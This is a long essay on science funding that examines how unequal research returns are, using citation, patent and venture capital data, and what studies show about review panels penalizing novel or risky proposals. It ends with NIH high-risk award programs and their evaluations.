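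Formal rules don't guarantee a fair result. In 2011 the economist Donna Ginther and her colleagues reported that Black applicants were about 10 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win NIH research funding, after controlling for training, publications and earlier awards. The researchers were able to find this gap because the NIH kept records of everyone who applied. A funder that finds people through its contacts has no list of those it never considered, so nobody could run the same test on its grants.

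Review also catches mistakes. A program officer may understand a disease well and still miss that a trial has too few patients to give an answer, or that another laboratory has already tried the method. Several specialists reading the same proposal are more likely to notice such problems. A funder can seek outside reviews and still make the decision itself, which limits the harm if reviewers are too cautious about unfamiliar ideas. Open Philanthropy did this with some of the NIH rejects, and Convergent did much the same with its FROs.

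Finally, expert review helps protect public trust. Taxpayers can't judge most research themselves, and good projects can sound ridiculous. From 1975 to 1988, Senator William Proxmire gave a monthly Golden Fleece Award to what he considered wasteful federal spending, and he often targeted research grants. An agency that has used independent reviewers can at least show that qualified people with nothing to gain thought the work was worthwhile.

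Independent review also protects scientists from officials. When the NIH stopped awards that had already passed review, outsiders could see that the reviewers' judgments were not the reason. A private foundation needs this protection less because a government can't easily cancel its grants. If a public agency copied hits-based giving by using fewer reviewers and giving individual staff more freedom, it would also give more power to whoever can dismiss those staff.

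## How unequal the returns to research are

How much a funder should trust a very high estimate of a research project's value depends on how much projects differ in value. If the best project in a hundred is worth three times the average, a funder who misses it loses little. If it is worth fifty times the average, it accounts for half of what the hundred projects achieve. Funders who practice hits-based giving assume that research is closer to the second case.

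### The arithmetic of concentration

Economists often describe extreme inequality with a Pareto distribution, the best-known kind of power law. Under this distribution, if every project is worth at least m, the chance that a project is worth more than x is (m/x)^α. A lower exponent α means more inequality, because large values become rare more slowly. If α is 2, projects worth ten times as much are a hundred times as rare, and if α is 1, they are ten times as rare.

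If the value of projects follows a Pareto distribution with exponent α above 1, the top fraction q of projects accounts for a share q^(1−1/α) of the total value. With α = 1.16, the power is about 0.138, so the top 20% of projects account for 0.2^0.138, or 80%, of the value, and the top 1% account for 0.01^0.138, or 53%. With α = 1.5, the top 1% account for 22%.

The main rival to the Pareto distribution is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve. Lognormals tend to arise when many independent factors multiply together, as they might in research. A discovery that changes medicine needs a good question, a method that works and someone able to turn the result into a treatment, and a failure in any of these can wipe out most of the value. A lognormal can also be very unequal, but its extreme values become rare faster than those of a Pareto distribution.

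| Distribution of value | Share of top 20% | Share of top 1% | Share of top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 28% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 5% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 34% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Lognormal (standard deviation of the logarithm 1.68) | 80% | 26% | 2% |

The top fifth of projects would hold 80% of the value under either the lognormal distribution or the Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, so that figure alone can't show which one applies. But the top 0.01% of projects would hold 2% of the value under the lognormal and 28% under the Pareto. A funder who hopes that a single grant will make up for decades of failures is counting on something like the Pareto distribution.

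### Why track records mislead

When α is 2 or less, the variance, a standard measure of spread, is infinite. One more hit can then change a portfolio's average drastically. If α is above 1, the average still settles as the funder makes more grants, but slowly. When the variance is finite, a funder needs four times as many grants to halve the typical error in the average. With α = 1.5 it needs eight times as many, and with α = 1.16 about 150 times as many.

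If two foundations each pick fifty projects at random from a field where α is 1.16, each has about a 60% chance of picking none of the top 1% (0.99^50). If one picks none and the other picks exactly one, the second will on average achieve about three times as much. An outsider would probably credit its staff, although the difference was due to luck.

*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) simulates this problem for investors. It uses an α of 1.05, at which about two-thirds of single investments lose money, and draws 100,000 imaginary funds of each size from 1 to 300 investments. The chance that a whole fund loses money comes close to zero only above 200 investments. Under these assumptions, the long-run average return is more than seven times the money invested, but even the simulated market of 60,000 investments would usually average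 far less, because much of the long-run average comes from winners too rare to appear in it. A foundation with thirty grants in a field this unequal could learn almost nothing about the average return from their results.

### Citations and patents

Citations are the easiest measure to study, because databases record millions of them. They show how often later papers refer to a paper, which reflects other scientists' attention more than any benefit to the public. *How Popular is Your Paper?* covered 783,339 papers published in 1981 and the 6.7 million citations they had received by June 1997. The most cited papers seemed to follow a power law with an α of about 2. (Many researchers instead quote the exponent of the density curve, which is α + 1, but all the values given here are α.)

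Stricter tests have weakened that finding. Brzezinski (2014, *Power laws in citation distributions*) examined 2.2 million articles in 27 fields and rejected the power law in 13 of them, and in 10 of those 13 a lognormal fitted better. In the other fields α ranged from about 2.2 to 3.7, but the power law usually described less than 1% of papers, and he could rarely distinguish it from the alternatives. He also cites an earlier analysis of 3.9 million articles, in which the top 2% or so received about 13.5% of all citations. That is unequal, but far less than the 53% that the top 1% hold when α is 1.16.

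Narrower comparisons also favor the lognormal. *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years* (Thelwall and Wilson, 2015) found the pure power law unsuitable for papers from one subject and year, even the most cited ones. It preferred either a lognormal or a "hooked" power law, which adds a parameter, though neither was always best. *Citation count distributions for large monodisciplinary journals* (Thelwall, 2016) found that the lognormal usually fitted better within single journals. In a large archive of preprints, the lognormal fitted remarkably well except for roughly the top one in 100,000 papers, where both models failed (*Scientometric engineering*, 2021). Hits-based funders care most about those papers, but there are too few of them to settle which curve is right.

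Patents can be valued in money, usually by asking their owners or by looking at what owners will pay to keep them. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, used owners' estimates for German patents applied for in 1977 and kept for their full term. A few patents held a large part of the total value, and a lognormal distribution fitted the values better than a Pareto distribution.

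The economist Mark Schankerman estimated the value of patents from renewal fees instead. An owner who stops paying the fee presumably thinks the patent is worth less than the fee. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports that he studied nearly all French patent applications from 1969 to 1982 in four fields, and that a lognormal distribution fitted best in all four, including pharmaceuticals. But renewals provide little information about the most valuable patents, since the owner of a blockbuster drug keeps paying whether the patent is worth ten million or ten billion. They also measure what legal protection is worth to the company, not the drug's sales or its value to patients.

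Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that these distributions look roughly lognormal overall, but argue that their tails are fatter. They estimated α at 3 to 5 for patent citations and at only about 0.6 to 1 for financial measures, including owners' valuations in the Netherlands and Britain and the license income from Harvard's patents. A lower α means a fatter tail, so financial value is far more concentrated than citations. If the value of research is distributed like financial value, citation studies greatly understate how much the best projects matter.

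An α of 1 or less implies an infinite average, which is impossible for the value of real inventions. In practice, an estimate of the average mostly reflects the few largest values in the sample. Those values are also the least reliable part of this evidence, because the Harvard dataset is small and the other datasets rely on what owners believed their patents were worth.

Scherer and Harhoff (2000) made the broadest comparison, in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*. Across eight datasets on inventions and innovations, the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the total return. If the returns followed Pareto distributions, α would range from about 1.5 to 1.03. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that many failures are no reason to condemn a technology program, and that a program's results are uncertain even when it funds many projects.

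### Venture capital returns

Venture capital has better data on financial returns, because investors eventually sell their shares or write them off. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, studied American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the gross return. Many sale prices were missing and had to be estimated, but the result held under a wide range of assumptions. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, reports similar figures from more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Almost two-thirds lost money and about 4% returned ten times the investment or more.

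The clearest test of the curve's shape is Othman's (2020) *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, which analyzed 1,808 early-stage investments made through the investment platform AngelList. Among investments that gained value, a lognormal distribution fit the returns well up to about ten times the original investment. Above that, returns followed a power law with an α of about 1.3. The best investment had returned over 100 times its cost, which would be virtually impossible under the lognormal distribution. Some of these gains were unrealized, based on valuations of companies that had not yet been sold.

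Othman also drew random portfolios of ten investments from the same data. Before fees, about two-thirds did worse than an equal investment in every company, usually because they missed the largest winners. AngelList earns money when people invest widely through its platform, so it has an interest in this result, but any distribution this skewed would produce a similar one.

Paul Graham described such returns in *Black Swan Farming* (Graham, 2012). He had co-founded Y Combinator, which invests small sums in large groups of new start-ups, and he put the total value of the companies it had funded at around $10 billion, about three-quarters of it in Dropbox and Airbnb. He thought the biggest winners could return 10,000 times the investment, so for each one Y Combinator could back a thousand companies that returned nothing and still multiply its money by ten.

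The best venture funds also have larger winners. a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* defines a home run as an investment that returns more than ten times its cost. Home runs returned an average of about 20 times their cost in good funds and almost 70 times in great ones. That may reflect skill, but luck would produce the same pattern, since one enormous winner is enough to make a fund great.

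### How venture firms limit their losses

Staged funding can make a start-up worth backing even when funding it all at once would be a bad investment. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives the example of a start-up that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of becoming worth $1 billion. Its expected value is $10 million, so funding it outright loses $1 million on average.

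Now suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result. After a good result the start-up's chance of success is 10%, and after a bad one it is zero, so the overall chance is still 1%. An investor who sees a good result pays $11 million for something worth $100 million on average, a gain of $89 million. An investor who sees a bad result stops. The chance to run the test is therefore worth 10% of $89 million, or $8.9 million, and the start-up is worth exploring if the test costs less than that. The same reasoning applies if the odds of success are half as good, but a test that doesn't change anyone's estimate is worth nothing.

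Venture firms have to work this way because they are poor at judging companies at first. At one successful firm that Kerr and colleagues studied, the correlation between partners' ratings of companies at the first investment and the eventual returns was only 0.1. This approach also affects which ideas get funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf report that the cost of a first test of an internet business had fallen from about $5 million to less than $50,000. But testing a new way to produce renewable energy often requires a full-sized plant, and venture firms largely withdrew from solar and biofuel companies after a brief period of enthusiasm.

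A foundation that copied staged funding could develop the same bias toward ideas that are cheap to test. The biologist with the bacterium theory might get $50,000 to look for the bacterium in stored tissue samples before asking for a full grant. Open Philanthropy's cancer vaccine trial in dogs was harder to split into stages, because it took years for enough dogs to fall ill to compare the two groups.

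It is also hard to stop funding a project. Investors may keep funding a company because a partner is attached to it or because they want a reputation for standing by founders. A program officer has the same motives to continue, without the pressure of investors who want their money back.

### Where the comparison with research breaks down

Successful research can take much longer to recognize than a successful start-up. When a start-up raises a new round of money, outsiders put a price on it, and if it becomes big enough, people will trade its shares. Early fundraising can mislead, since Graham saw no useful link between how many companies in a Y Combinator group raised money soon afterwards and whether the group contained a big winner. But he still expected to recognize a winner after about two years. A half-finished experiment has no price, and other scientists took more than a decade to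 pursue Judah Folkman's work on blood vessels and cancer.

An investor who owns shares also doesn't have to work out what the investment changed. The venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and by the time Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, it was worth more than $4 billion. Sequoia kept that profit whether or not another firm would have invested in its place. A foundation in Sequoia's position could claim credit only for the difference its grant made, which would be small if another funder had been waiting. The value that grants add may therefore be less concentrated than the value of the discoveries.

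Spillovers, the benefits that go to people who neither did nor paid for the work, complicate the measurement further. A patent's value to its owner excludes what patients gain and what rival laboratories learn from it. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that these benefits may be especially large in early-stage basic research. Spillovers raise the value of research, but they make returns more unequal only if the best projects produce a disproportionate share of the spillovers.

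When a start-up closes, its investors usually lose most of their money, but a failed experiment can save other laboratories from repeating it. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that this often raises the expected return on later research, even if the people who ran the experiment gain little. Long shots in science are therefore somewhat better bets than the grant in Karnofsky's example, which has a 90% chance of achieving nothing. But other laboratories learn only from failures they hear about, and negative results may never be shared if no journal will publish them.

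### Risk and reward in science

Investors have reason to expect higher returns from riskier assets. If a risky share had the same expected return as a safe one, most buyers would avoid it, and its price would fall until the expected return made up for the risk. Research proposals have no similar adjustment, so a hopeless project can cost as much as a promising one, and an applicant doesn't have to offer a larger discovery to make up for worse odds.

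Azoulay and Greenblatt likewise think the link between risk and reward in science is "probably not systematic". Their main counterexample is the Human Genome Project. They also mention Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who argued that colleagues should wash their hands. His proposal involved little technical risk, and the main danger was to his career. Overconfidence in their own ideas may also lead scientists to propose projects that aren't worth the risk.

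Their study includes some evidence that riskier research has higher returns. Among the NIH grants that were renewed, those they classed as riskier led to papers that patents cited more often. But NIH renewed risky grants less often, so the ones it did renew had probably met a higher standard. They may have done better because they were unusually good, so the result doesn't show how the average risky project compares with the average safe one.

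### The cost of missing a hit

If returns are as concentrated as the financial data suggest, rejecting the best project can do more harm than funding dozens of poor ones. Othman (2019) described the regret from missing the best early-stage investment as "theoretically infinite" and advised investors to back every credible deal. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report in *Catching outliers* that some major venture firms guard against such mistakes by letting one enthusiastic partner approve an early investment, while requiring a majority for later and larger ones. Fast Grants' reviewers followed much the same principle.

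Making more grants helps, but it gives limited protection against having no big successes. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) compares funds of 5 to 40 investments. The expected number of companies worth over $1 billion grew roughly in proportion to the number of investments, but each additional investment did less to reduce the chance of having none.

Concentrated returns don't show that unlikely projects are better, because an enormous success may be one that everybody expected. Suppose two projects cost the same and would be equally valuable if they worked, but one has a 50% chance of working and the other 5%. The likelier project has ten times the expected value, however concentrated returns are in its field. Funding the less likely project makes sense only if its payoff is large enough to make up for the longer odds, or if the likelier project would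 get its money anyway.

Graham looks for start-ups that might succeed on a huge scale, and warns that a group can be very likely to succeed in a small way but have almost no chance of a huge success. A research funder who followed his advice would turn down safe projects that could never matter much, but would not turn down a project just because it was safe. He also reminds investors that the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad. When a funder with a fixed budget supports one of those, the grant also uses up money that could have gone to another applicant, perhaps the one with the hit.

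## Whether expert review penalizes novel and risky proposals

If a few projects produce much of the value of research, reviewers do the most harm when they mark down the kinds of proposals that include those projects. Many scientists are sure this happens. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that successful investigators and policy makers have complained about it for years in newspapers, journals and testimony to Congress, but that there was surprisingly little evidence. Existing studies measure how reviewers respond to novelty and to risk, and reviewers don't seem to treat the two alike.

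### Blind scores at a medical school

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on novelty. It used 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease from a real grant competition at an American medical school. The reviewers were 142 of the university's own researchers, about two-thirds of whom had never published on these diseases. Each scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's names, and reviewers worked alone, so neither reputation nor committee discussion could affect the scores.

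The researchers measured novelty using the subject terms that librarians assign to medical papers. A librarian gave each proposal about 12 terms, and the researchers calculated what share of the possible pairs of those terms had never appeared together in roughly 21 million earlier papers. For example, a proposal tagged with a bacterium and a disease would contain a new pair if no earlier paper had been tagged with both.

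In the main estimate, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower on a 10-point scale than the least novel. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

This finding rests on only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the researchers had full background data only for applicants from the university itself. With about 14 reviewers per proposal, that is roughly fifty proposals, and the most novel fifth may be only about ten. The estimate also depends on adjusting for factors such as topic, the applicant's publications and the proposal's layout. Without any adjustment, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues defend the adjustments and report that adding more left the result much the same. They accept that very novel ideas may be worse on average.

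The random assignment gives much firmer support to Boudreau and colleagues' other main finding, that reviewers were harsher on work close to their own. Reviewers who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average, and the most distant reviewers scored proposals about a point higher than the closest. Rivalry doesn't explain this well, since scores rose steadily with distance, with no sudden drop for a reviewer's nearest competitors. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's faults.

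The pattern may be different at the NIH, where reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss proposals together. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by the economist Danielle Li, who found that applications citing members of the review panel were more likely to win funding.

### Risky grants and their renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied actual NIH funding decisions. Outsiders can't see rejected applications, so the two examined whether scientists who already held an R01 were less likely to have it renewed if they had taken more risks. Their data cover 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015, of which about 45% led to renewal. They compared scientists of similar age, citation record and earlier funding who had faced the same study section.

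Since scientists don't agree on what risk is, the study uses four measures, all taken from the papers each grant produced. The first is extreme outcomes, meaning a wide gap between the grant's most cited and least cited papers. The second is disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it was built on, as if it had replaced that work. The third is pivoting, the share of subject-term pairs that don't appear in the scientist's papers from the previous five years. The fourth is standing out, the share of pairs that appear in no other grant the same study section funded that year for the same institute.

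On each measure, the riskiest tenth of grants had a lower renewal rate than the safest tenth. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and its last two columns split each difference by comparing each group with the grants in between.

| Measure of risk | Gap between safest and riskiest tenth | Advantage of the safest | Disadvantage of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | 9.5 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
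| Disruption | 11.1 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Pivoting | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Standing out | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

On the first measure, the NIH renewed about 51% of the safest grants and 42% of the riskiest, other things being equal. In every row, the advantage of the safest grants makes up more than half of the gap. For disruption it makes up four-fifths, and the most disruptive grants did better than those just below them. The NIH seems to reward safe grants somewhat more than it penalizes risky ones, although either would give scientists much the same reason to choose safer work.

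The gap appeared across the NIH's institutes and stayed fairly stable over the period. Scientists who proposed a departure from their earlier work and then made it lost about as much at renewal as those who pivoted after proposing something more familiar.

The measures are indirect, however. Two of them depend on citations that built up largely after the panel had decided, so reviewers were responding to something correlated with those citations. A wide spread in citations may mean only that one of the papers was poor, and a scientist who moves to a new subject may do weaker work there. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore claim a consistent association but do not claim that risk caused the lower renewal rate. They also think the true penalty could be larger, because they had to exclude grants that produced no papers, which include the clearest failures, and never saw the risky proposals that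 panels had rejected at the start.

### Novelty before and after the results

In the same NIH data, novelty was associated with a higher chance of renewal, and this benefit was about as large as the penalty for risk. This looks like the opposite of the finding at the medical school.

Part of the explanation may be that the two studies define novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs of terms that nobody had ever published together. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the previous three years. A laboratory that quickly takes up a fashionable technique is novel by the second definition, even if many others are doing the same. Azoulay and Greenblatt also tried a measure based on the age of the term pairs, similar to the one in Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya's 2020 paper on NIH funding of "edge science". This measure also favors scientists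 who are early to a growing subject, which is different from working on one that specialists reject.

The two groups of reviewers also saw ideas at different stages. Reviewers at the medical school scored untried ideas, while an NIH panel deciding on a renewal sees several years of results, and a new idea is much easier to like once it has produced good papers. Proposals too strange for the panel would never have won a first grant, so they are missing from the NIH data. The proposals that remain probably have the moderate novelty that the medical school's reviewers also liked.

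*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) examined all the applications to a leading Swiss funding program, and its findings are closer to those from the medical school. Scientists whose earlier papers were more novel received lower ratings on average and were less likely to win funding. The study did not measure the novelty of the proposals, however, and a scientist with unconventional papers may submit a conventional proposal. Ayoubi and Pezzoni later wrote that they had not shown whether the panels' lower ratings were justified. The Swiss National Science Foundation has since made its demand for novelty clearer to applicants and reviewers.

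The evidence that reviewers penalize risk is broader than the evidence that they penalize novelty. The evidence on novelty most likely means that reviewers welcome new ideas within a subject they recognize but mark down proposals with almost no precedent. Most ideas that interest a contrarian funder have almost no precedent, but the evidence on how reviewers treat such ideas comes from a few dozen proposals and one Swiss program.

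### Faults weigh more than strengths

The medical school's reviewers didn't have to please a committee or protect a budget, so their low marks for the most novel work must have come from their own judgment. Another experiment shows how reviewers form such judgments. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked 605 experienced reviewers to imagine listening to a colleague summarize a proposal on an NIH panel. Each reviewer scored one summary with no weaknesses and another with a risky plan, a less proven lead scientist, or both.

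The riskier version got a worse score from 65% of reviewers when the risk lay in the scientist, 79% when it lay in the plan, and 88% when it lay in both. All the summaries described the importance and originality of the work in the same terms, and reviewers' typical marks for both qualities stayed about the same. But those marks had less influence on the overall score in the risky versions. Reviewers also rated the research facilities lower in those versions, although the description of them hadn't changed.

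Gallo and Schmaling suggest that this happens partly because a proposal's faults are more concrete than its benefits. In one summary of a risky proposal, the scientists could not complete the later stages if the treatment proved toxic in the first. The possible benefit was described only as a "high potential for translational impact". Reviewers can always ask what happens if the first experiment fails, but nobody can describe in similar detail a treatment that may exist in twenty years.

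That example limits what we can conclude from the experiment. When every later stage of a plan depends on the first, the plan has a weakness that a careful scientist might have avoided and a good reviewer should notice. The experiment did not include a version in which the risk was necessary for a much greater discovery.

Reviewers don't seem to see themselves as cautious. In a survey reported by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS 2018), most reviewers said that innovation and risk were essential to their rankings, but most applicants said that the feedback they received addressed neither. In Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, reviewers' results on a personality test meant to measure risk tolerance did not predict the overall scores they gave. Choosing more risk-tolerant reviewers might therefore achieve less than changing what reviewers have to write down.

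### What averaging does

The NIH averages reviewers' scores, which discards information about how much the reviewers disagreed. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists would also ignore disagreement. They gave sets of four real project descriptions, each with thirty invented reviewer scores, to 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants, and asked them to rank the four for funding.

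The researchers cared mostly about the average score, but they also preferred projects that had divided the reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points worse on the NIH's nine-point scale if the variance of the scores was 1 higher. The bacterium proposal that got ten 1s and ten 6s has a mean of 3.5. Every score is 2.5 from the mean, so the variance is 6.25, and the disagreement would offset about 0.6 points. That would bring the proposal to roughly 2.9, just ahead of the rival that everybody gave a 3.

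Few cases are as extreme, and most decisions would stay the same. Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of scores, including some from earlier simulations of NIH review. About 4–6% of the funded projects changed, or around 10% with the preferences of the scientists closest to each subject. Specialists who score nearby work harshly may therefore be the most willing to see a divisive proposal funded. Even a change of 4–6% would affect a lot of money at the NIH's scale.

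These are opinions about invented scores, from the 9% of invited scientists who finished either of the study's two experiments. They don't show that divisive projects turn out better, and outsiders can't check that with NIH data because the agency destroys individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality. Carson and colleagues point out that disagreement could be used to break ties, a modest step with little downside. In one simulation of NIH review, five proposals near the top had the same average score.

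Averaging reviewers' scores can't be the main reason very novel proposals score lower. At the medical school, individual reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores, and those scores were no more scattered than the rest, so a funder that rewarded disagreement would have helped them little. Gallo and Schmaling's risky summaries, by contrast, received scores that were both worse and more spread out. A rule that favored disagreement would help risky projects, but it would help the badly planned ones along with the bold ones, because reviewers also disagree about how serious a fault is.

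How a panel reaches its scores may matter as much as how the NIH combines them. Gallo and Schmaling cite research showing that most panel members give scores close to those of the few who read the full application, and that discussion changes those few scores very little. Twenty votes can therefore reflect only about three independent opinions. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an experiment in which reviewers lowered their scores after seeing lower ones from colleagues by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. They suggest that a proposal is more likely to find an enthusiastic champion if every member reads it independently before the meeting.

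### Scarce money and cautious applicants

Francis Collins, who directed the NIH from 2009 to 2021, said that peer review becomes more conservative when money is tight. Carson and colleagues tested this with another 250 scientists, who each picked four projects out of ten and then learned that the budget would cover only three. The project they dropped tended to have a lower average score and more disagreement among its reviewers than the ones they kept. But when the researchers offered money for a fifth project instead, the scientists didn't seek out a divisive one. Budget cuts therefore seem to hurt contentious proposals, and increasing the budget may not reverse that.

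The long NIH record also suggests that scarcity is only part of the explanation. Competition for R01 grants grew over the years Azoulay and Greenblatt studied, yet the penalty for risk changed little. They warn against reading too much into the trend because NIH policies also changed. Their data do not cover the sharp fall in success rates since 2025.

Self-censorship is the hardest cause to measure. Scientists who expect a panel to reject a bold idea may never submit it, and studies of review scores can't count unsubmitted proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff suspected self-censorship because the rejected NIH proposals they read were so conventional. In the Fast Grants survey, most recipients said they would change their research a lot if they could spend their funding freely. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an earlier comparison in which scientists on more flexible grants from the Howard Hughes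 Medical Institute, a private funder, took more risks than NIH grantees. This suggests funding terms change behavior, though it doesn't isolate the effect of review.

*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* found in Swiss data that scientists with a record of novel work were more likely than others to apply for funding, even though they were less likely to receive it. They may still have written safer proposals than they would have liked, which application rates can't show.

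Azoulay and Greenblatt face a related problem, since they also count a grant as not renewed if the scientist never applied for renewal. They think most did apply, because the renewal rate in their sample in 2015 (35.9%) was close to the official success rate for renewal applications (34.5%). If some risk-takers didn't apply because they expected to be rejected, their grants would go unrenewed without reviewers having turned them down.

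### How much caution is too much

Azoulay and Greenblatt take seriously the idea that panels may be partly right to be stricter with risky projects, though they expect working scientists to find it ridiculous. A panel that believed every ambitious claim would fund many projects that teach nothing when they fail. Public agencies also have to show politicians a steady record of success. But an agency with thousands of projects can absorb failures far better than a scientist whose laboratory may close, so its reviewers have less reason than applicants to avoid risk.

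To test whether the penalty is too large, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at cases in which reviewers know least about the work's potential value. Trying the work is more valuable in these cases because it reveals more, so the penalty should be smaller if panels weigh risk sensibly. Instead, on most measures, it was larger in more novel areas of research, for scientists on their first R01 and for those early in their careers, while members of the National Academy of Sciences faced a smaller one.

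This is suggestive, but some of the estimates are imprecise, and the extra penalty for novel work was clear on only two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out. Reviewers may also have good reason to doubt a newcomer with a risky plan, since nobody has yet seen that person recover from a failed experiment. Still, the penalty for pivoting seems especially hard on young researchers, who often have to leave their supervisor's subject to show they can work independently.

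They also found that risk was linked to later patents among renewed grants, which they take as a sign that risky grants faced too high a bar. The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination, in which people hired despite prejudice against them outperform their colleagues.

The test works properly only for borderline cases, and Azoulay and Greenblatt compared averages. If risky projects vary more in quality than safe ones, the risky winners will include more exceptional projects and have a higher average even when a panel applies the same standard to everyone. On the measure of extreme outcomes, the link with patents also reversed once the researchers controlled for the original grant's productivity. An excessive penalty is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that a penalty exists.

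*Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento 2025) describes a registered trial in Europe that may help to show where the penalty arises. Four reviewers assess each of 133 real proposals. Three use the funder's ordinary form. The fourth first lists the project's possible outcomes, rates the value of each from 0 to 10 and estimates its probability, then fills in the ordinary form. The researchers use these answers to calculate the project's expected value, which hits-based funders say they care about. If ranking proposals by expected value gives a different order from the ordinary scores, reviewers are probably losing sight of the possible benefits when they merge everything into one overall grade.

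The trial was due to finish collecting reviews in December 2025, and its registry entry lists no results. Two features of the design will limit what it can show. The new form goes to whichever reviewer joins last, and people who accept late may differ from those who accept early. The scale also stops at 10, so a reviewer who thinks one outcome would be worth a hundred ordinary successes cannot record that.

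## What government high-risk programs have achieved

If ordinary review panels are too cautious, a government can set money aside for bolder work and choose the recipients differently. Some agencies keep their panels but tell them to look for daring ideas. Others let a program manager choose. The manager picks a problem, hires several teams to work on it and can stop the ones that fall behind.

A program that takes more risk should produce both more big successes and more failures than an ordinary one. If it has more successes but fewer failures, it has probably found better scientists, which is useful but doesn't show that it funded riskier research.

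### Awards for boldness at the NIH

The NIH has created four awards for "high-risk, high-reward" research. The Pioneer Award, which began in 2004, is open to scientists at any stage of their careers. The New Innovator Award is for younger researchers who haven't won a large NIH grant. The other two are the Early Independence Award and the Transformative Research Award. Open Philanthropy invited rejected applicants for the Transformative Research Award to apply to it for funding.

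As of January 2019, NIH rules for the Pioneer Award required winners to pursue a new research direction and spend at least 51% of their research time on it for the first three years. Applicants didn't need preliminary data. Winners received $700,000 a year for up to five years, plus overhead costs.

The Pioneer program is very small. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) counts about seven new Pioneers a year, or about 35 at any time, at an annual cost of around $37 million. That is about 0.1% of the $34.4 billion the NIH then spent on outside research, though the paper gives the share as 0.15%, which assumes 49 awards. The New Innovator program is larger, with 35 awards expected in 2022. From 2017 to 2021, only 4.9% of Pioneer applicants succeeded, and the paper reports concern that such low odds discourage people from applying.

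The NIH also makes many exploratory grants, called R21s, of up to $275,000 over two years. Stephan and Franzoni doubt that these encourage much risk-taking. Scientists often use an R21 to prepare for an R01 application, so they have a strong reason to publish something quickly.

The two economists found no clear evidence on whether the NIH's high-risk programs had led to riskier research, and they guessed that the programs probably hadn't. Most evaluations had examined how the NIH chose the winners, not what the winners went on to do.

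### Pioneers and near misses

The NIH commissioned the IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute, part of the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, to conduct two evaluations that looked at results. The first followed the 35 scientists who won Pioneer Awards from 2004 to 2006 and, according to NIH slides, compared them with four other groups.

One group held R01 grants matched to the Pioneers'. Because a Pioneer Award pays more than a typical R01, the evaluators added a second group of R01 grants chosen to match the Pioneers' funding, which helps to separate the effect of the award's rules from that of its money. The third group was 39 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in 2005. Their funding was also flexible, but it was renewable and didn't require them to change direction. The last group, finalists who hadn't won a Pioneer Award, is the most informative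 because they had wanted the same award and come close to getting it.

Nintil, a blog that covers the organization of science, says the Pioneer program "seems to produce great results". But one would expect great results from people with outstanding records who each beat about twenty rivals, whatever the award's rules. The results also don't show that the Pioneers took more risks, since a funder could get the same results by paying excellent scientists to do safe work.

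The comparison could also understate the award's benefit. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) cite a finding that scientists' new research tends to have less impact the further it is from their earlier work. Pioneers had to change direction, so the award might have done some good even if they only equaled scientists who stayed with familiar topics.

The second evaluation covered the New Innovator Award. From 2007 to 2009 the NIH made 115 of these awards and turned down another 120 applicants who had scored well. Comparing the later careers of the two groups controls for much of the difference in applicants' strength, but not all, because the NIH had some reason to prefer the winners.

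Both evaluations were also too small to provide much evidence about rare successes. If 10% of New Innovators and 5% of the unfunded finalists made a major discovery, a comparison of 115 people with 120 would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. Average citations are easier to compare, but hits-based funders don't care much about averages that leave out the rare hit.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

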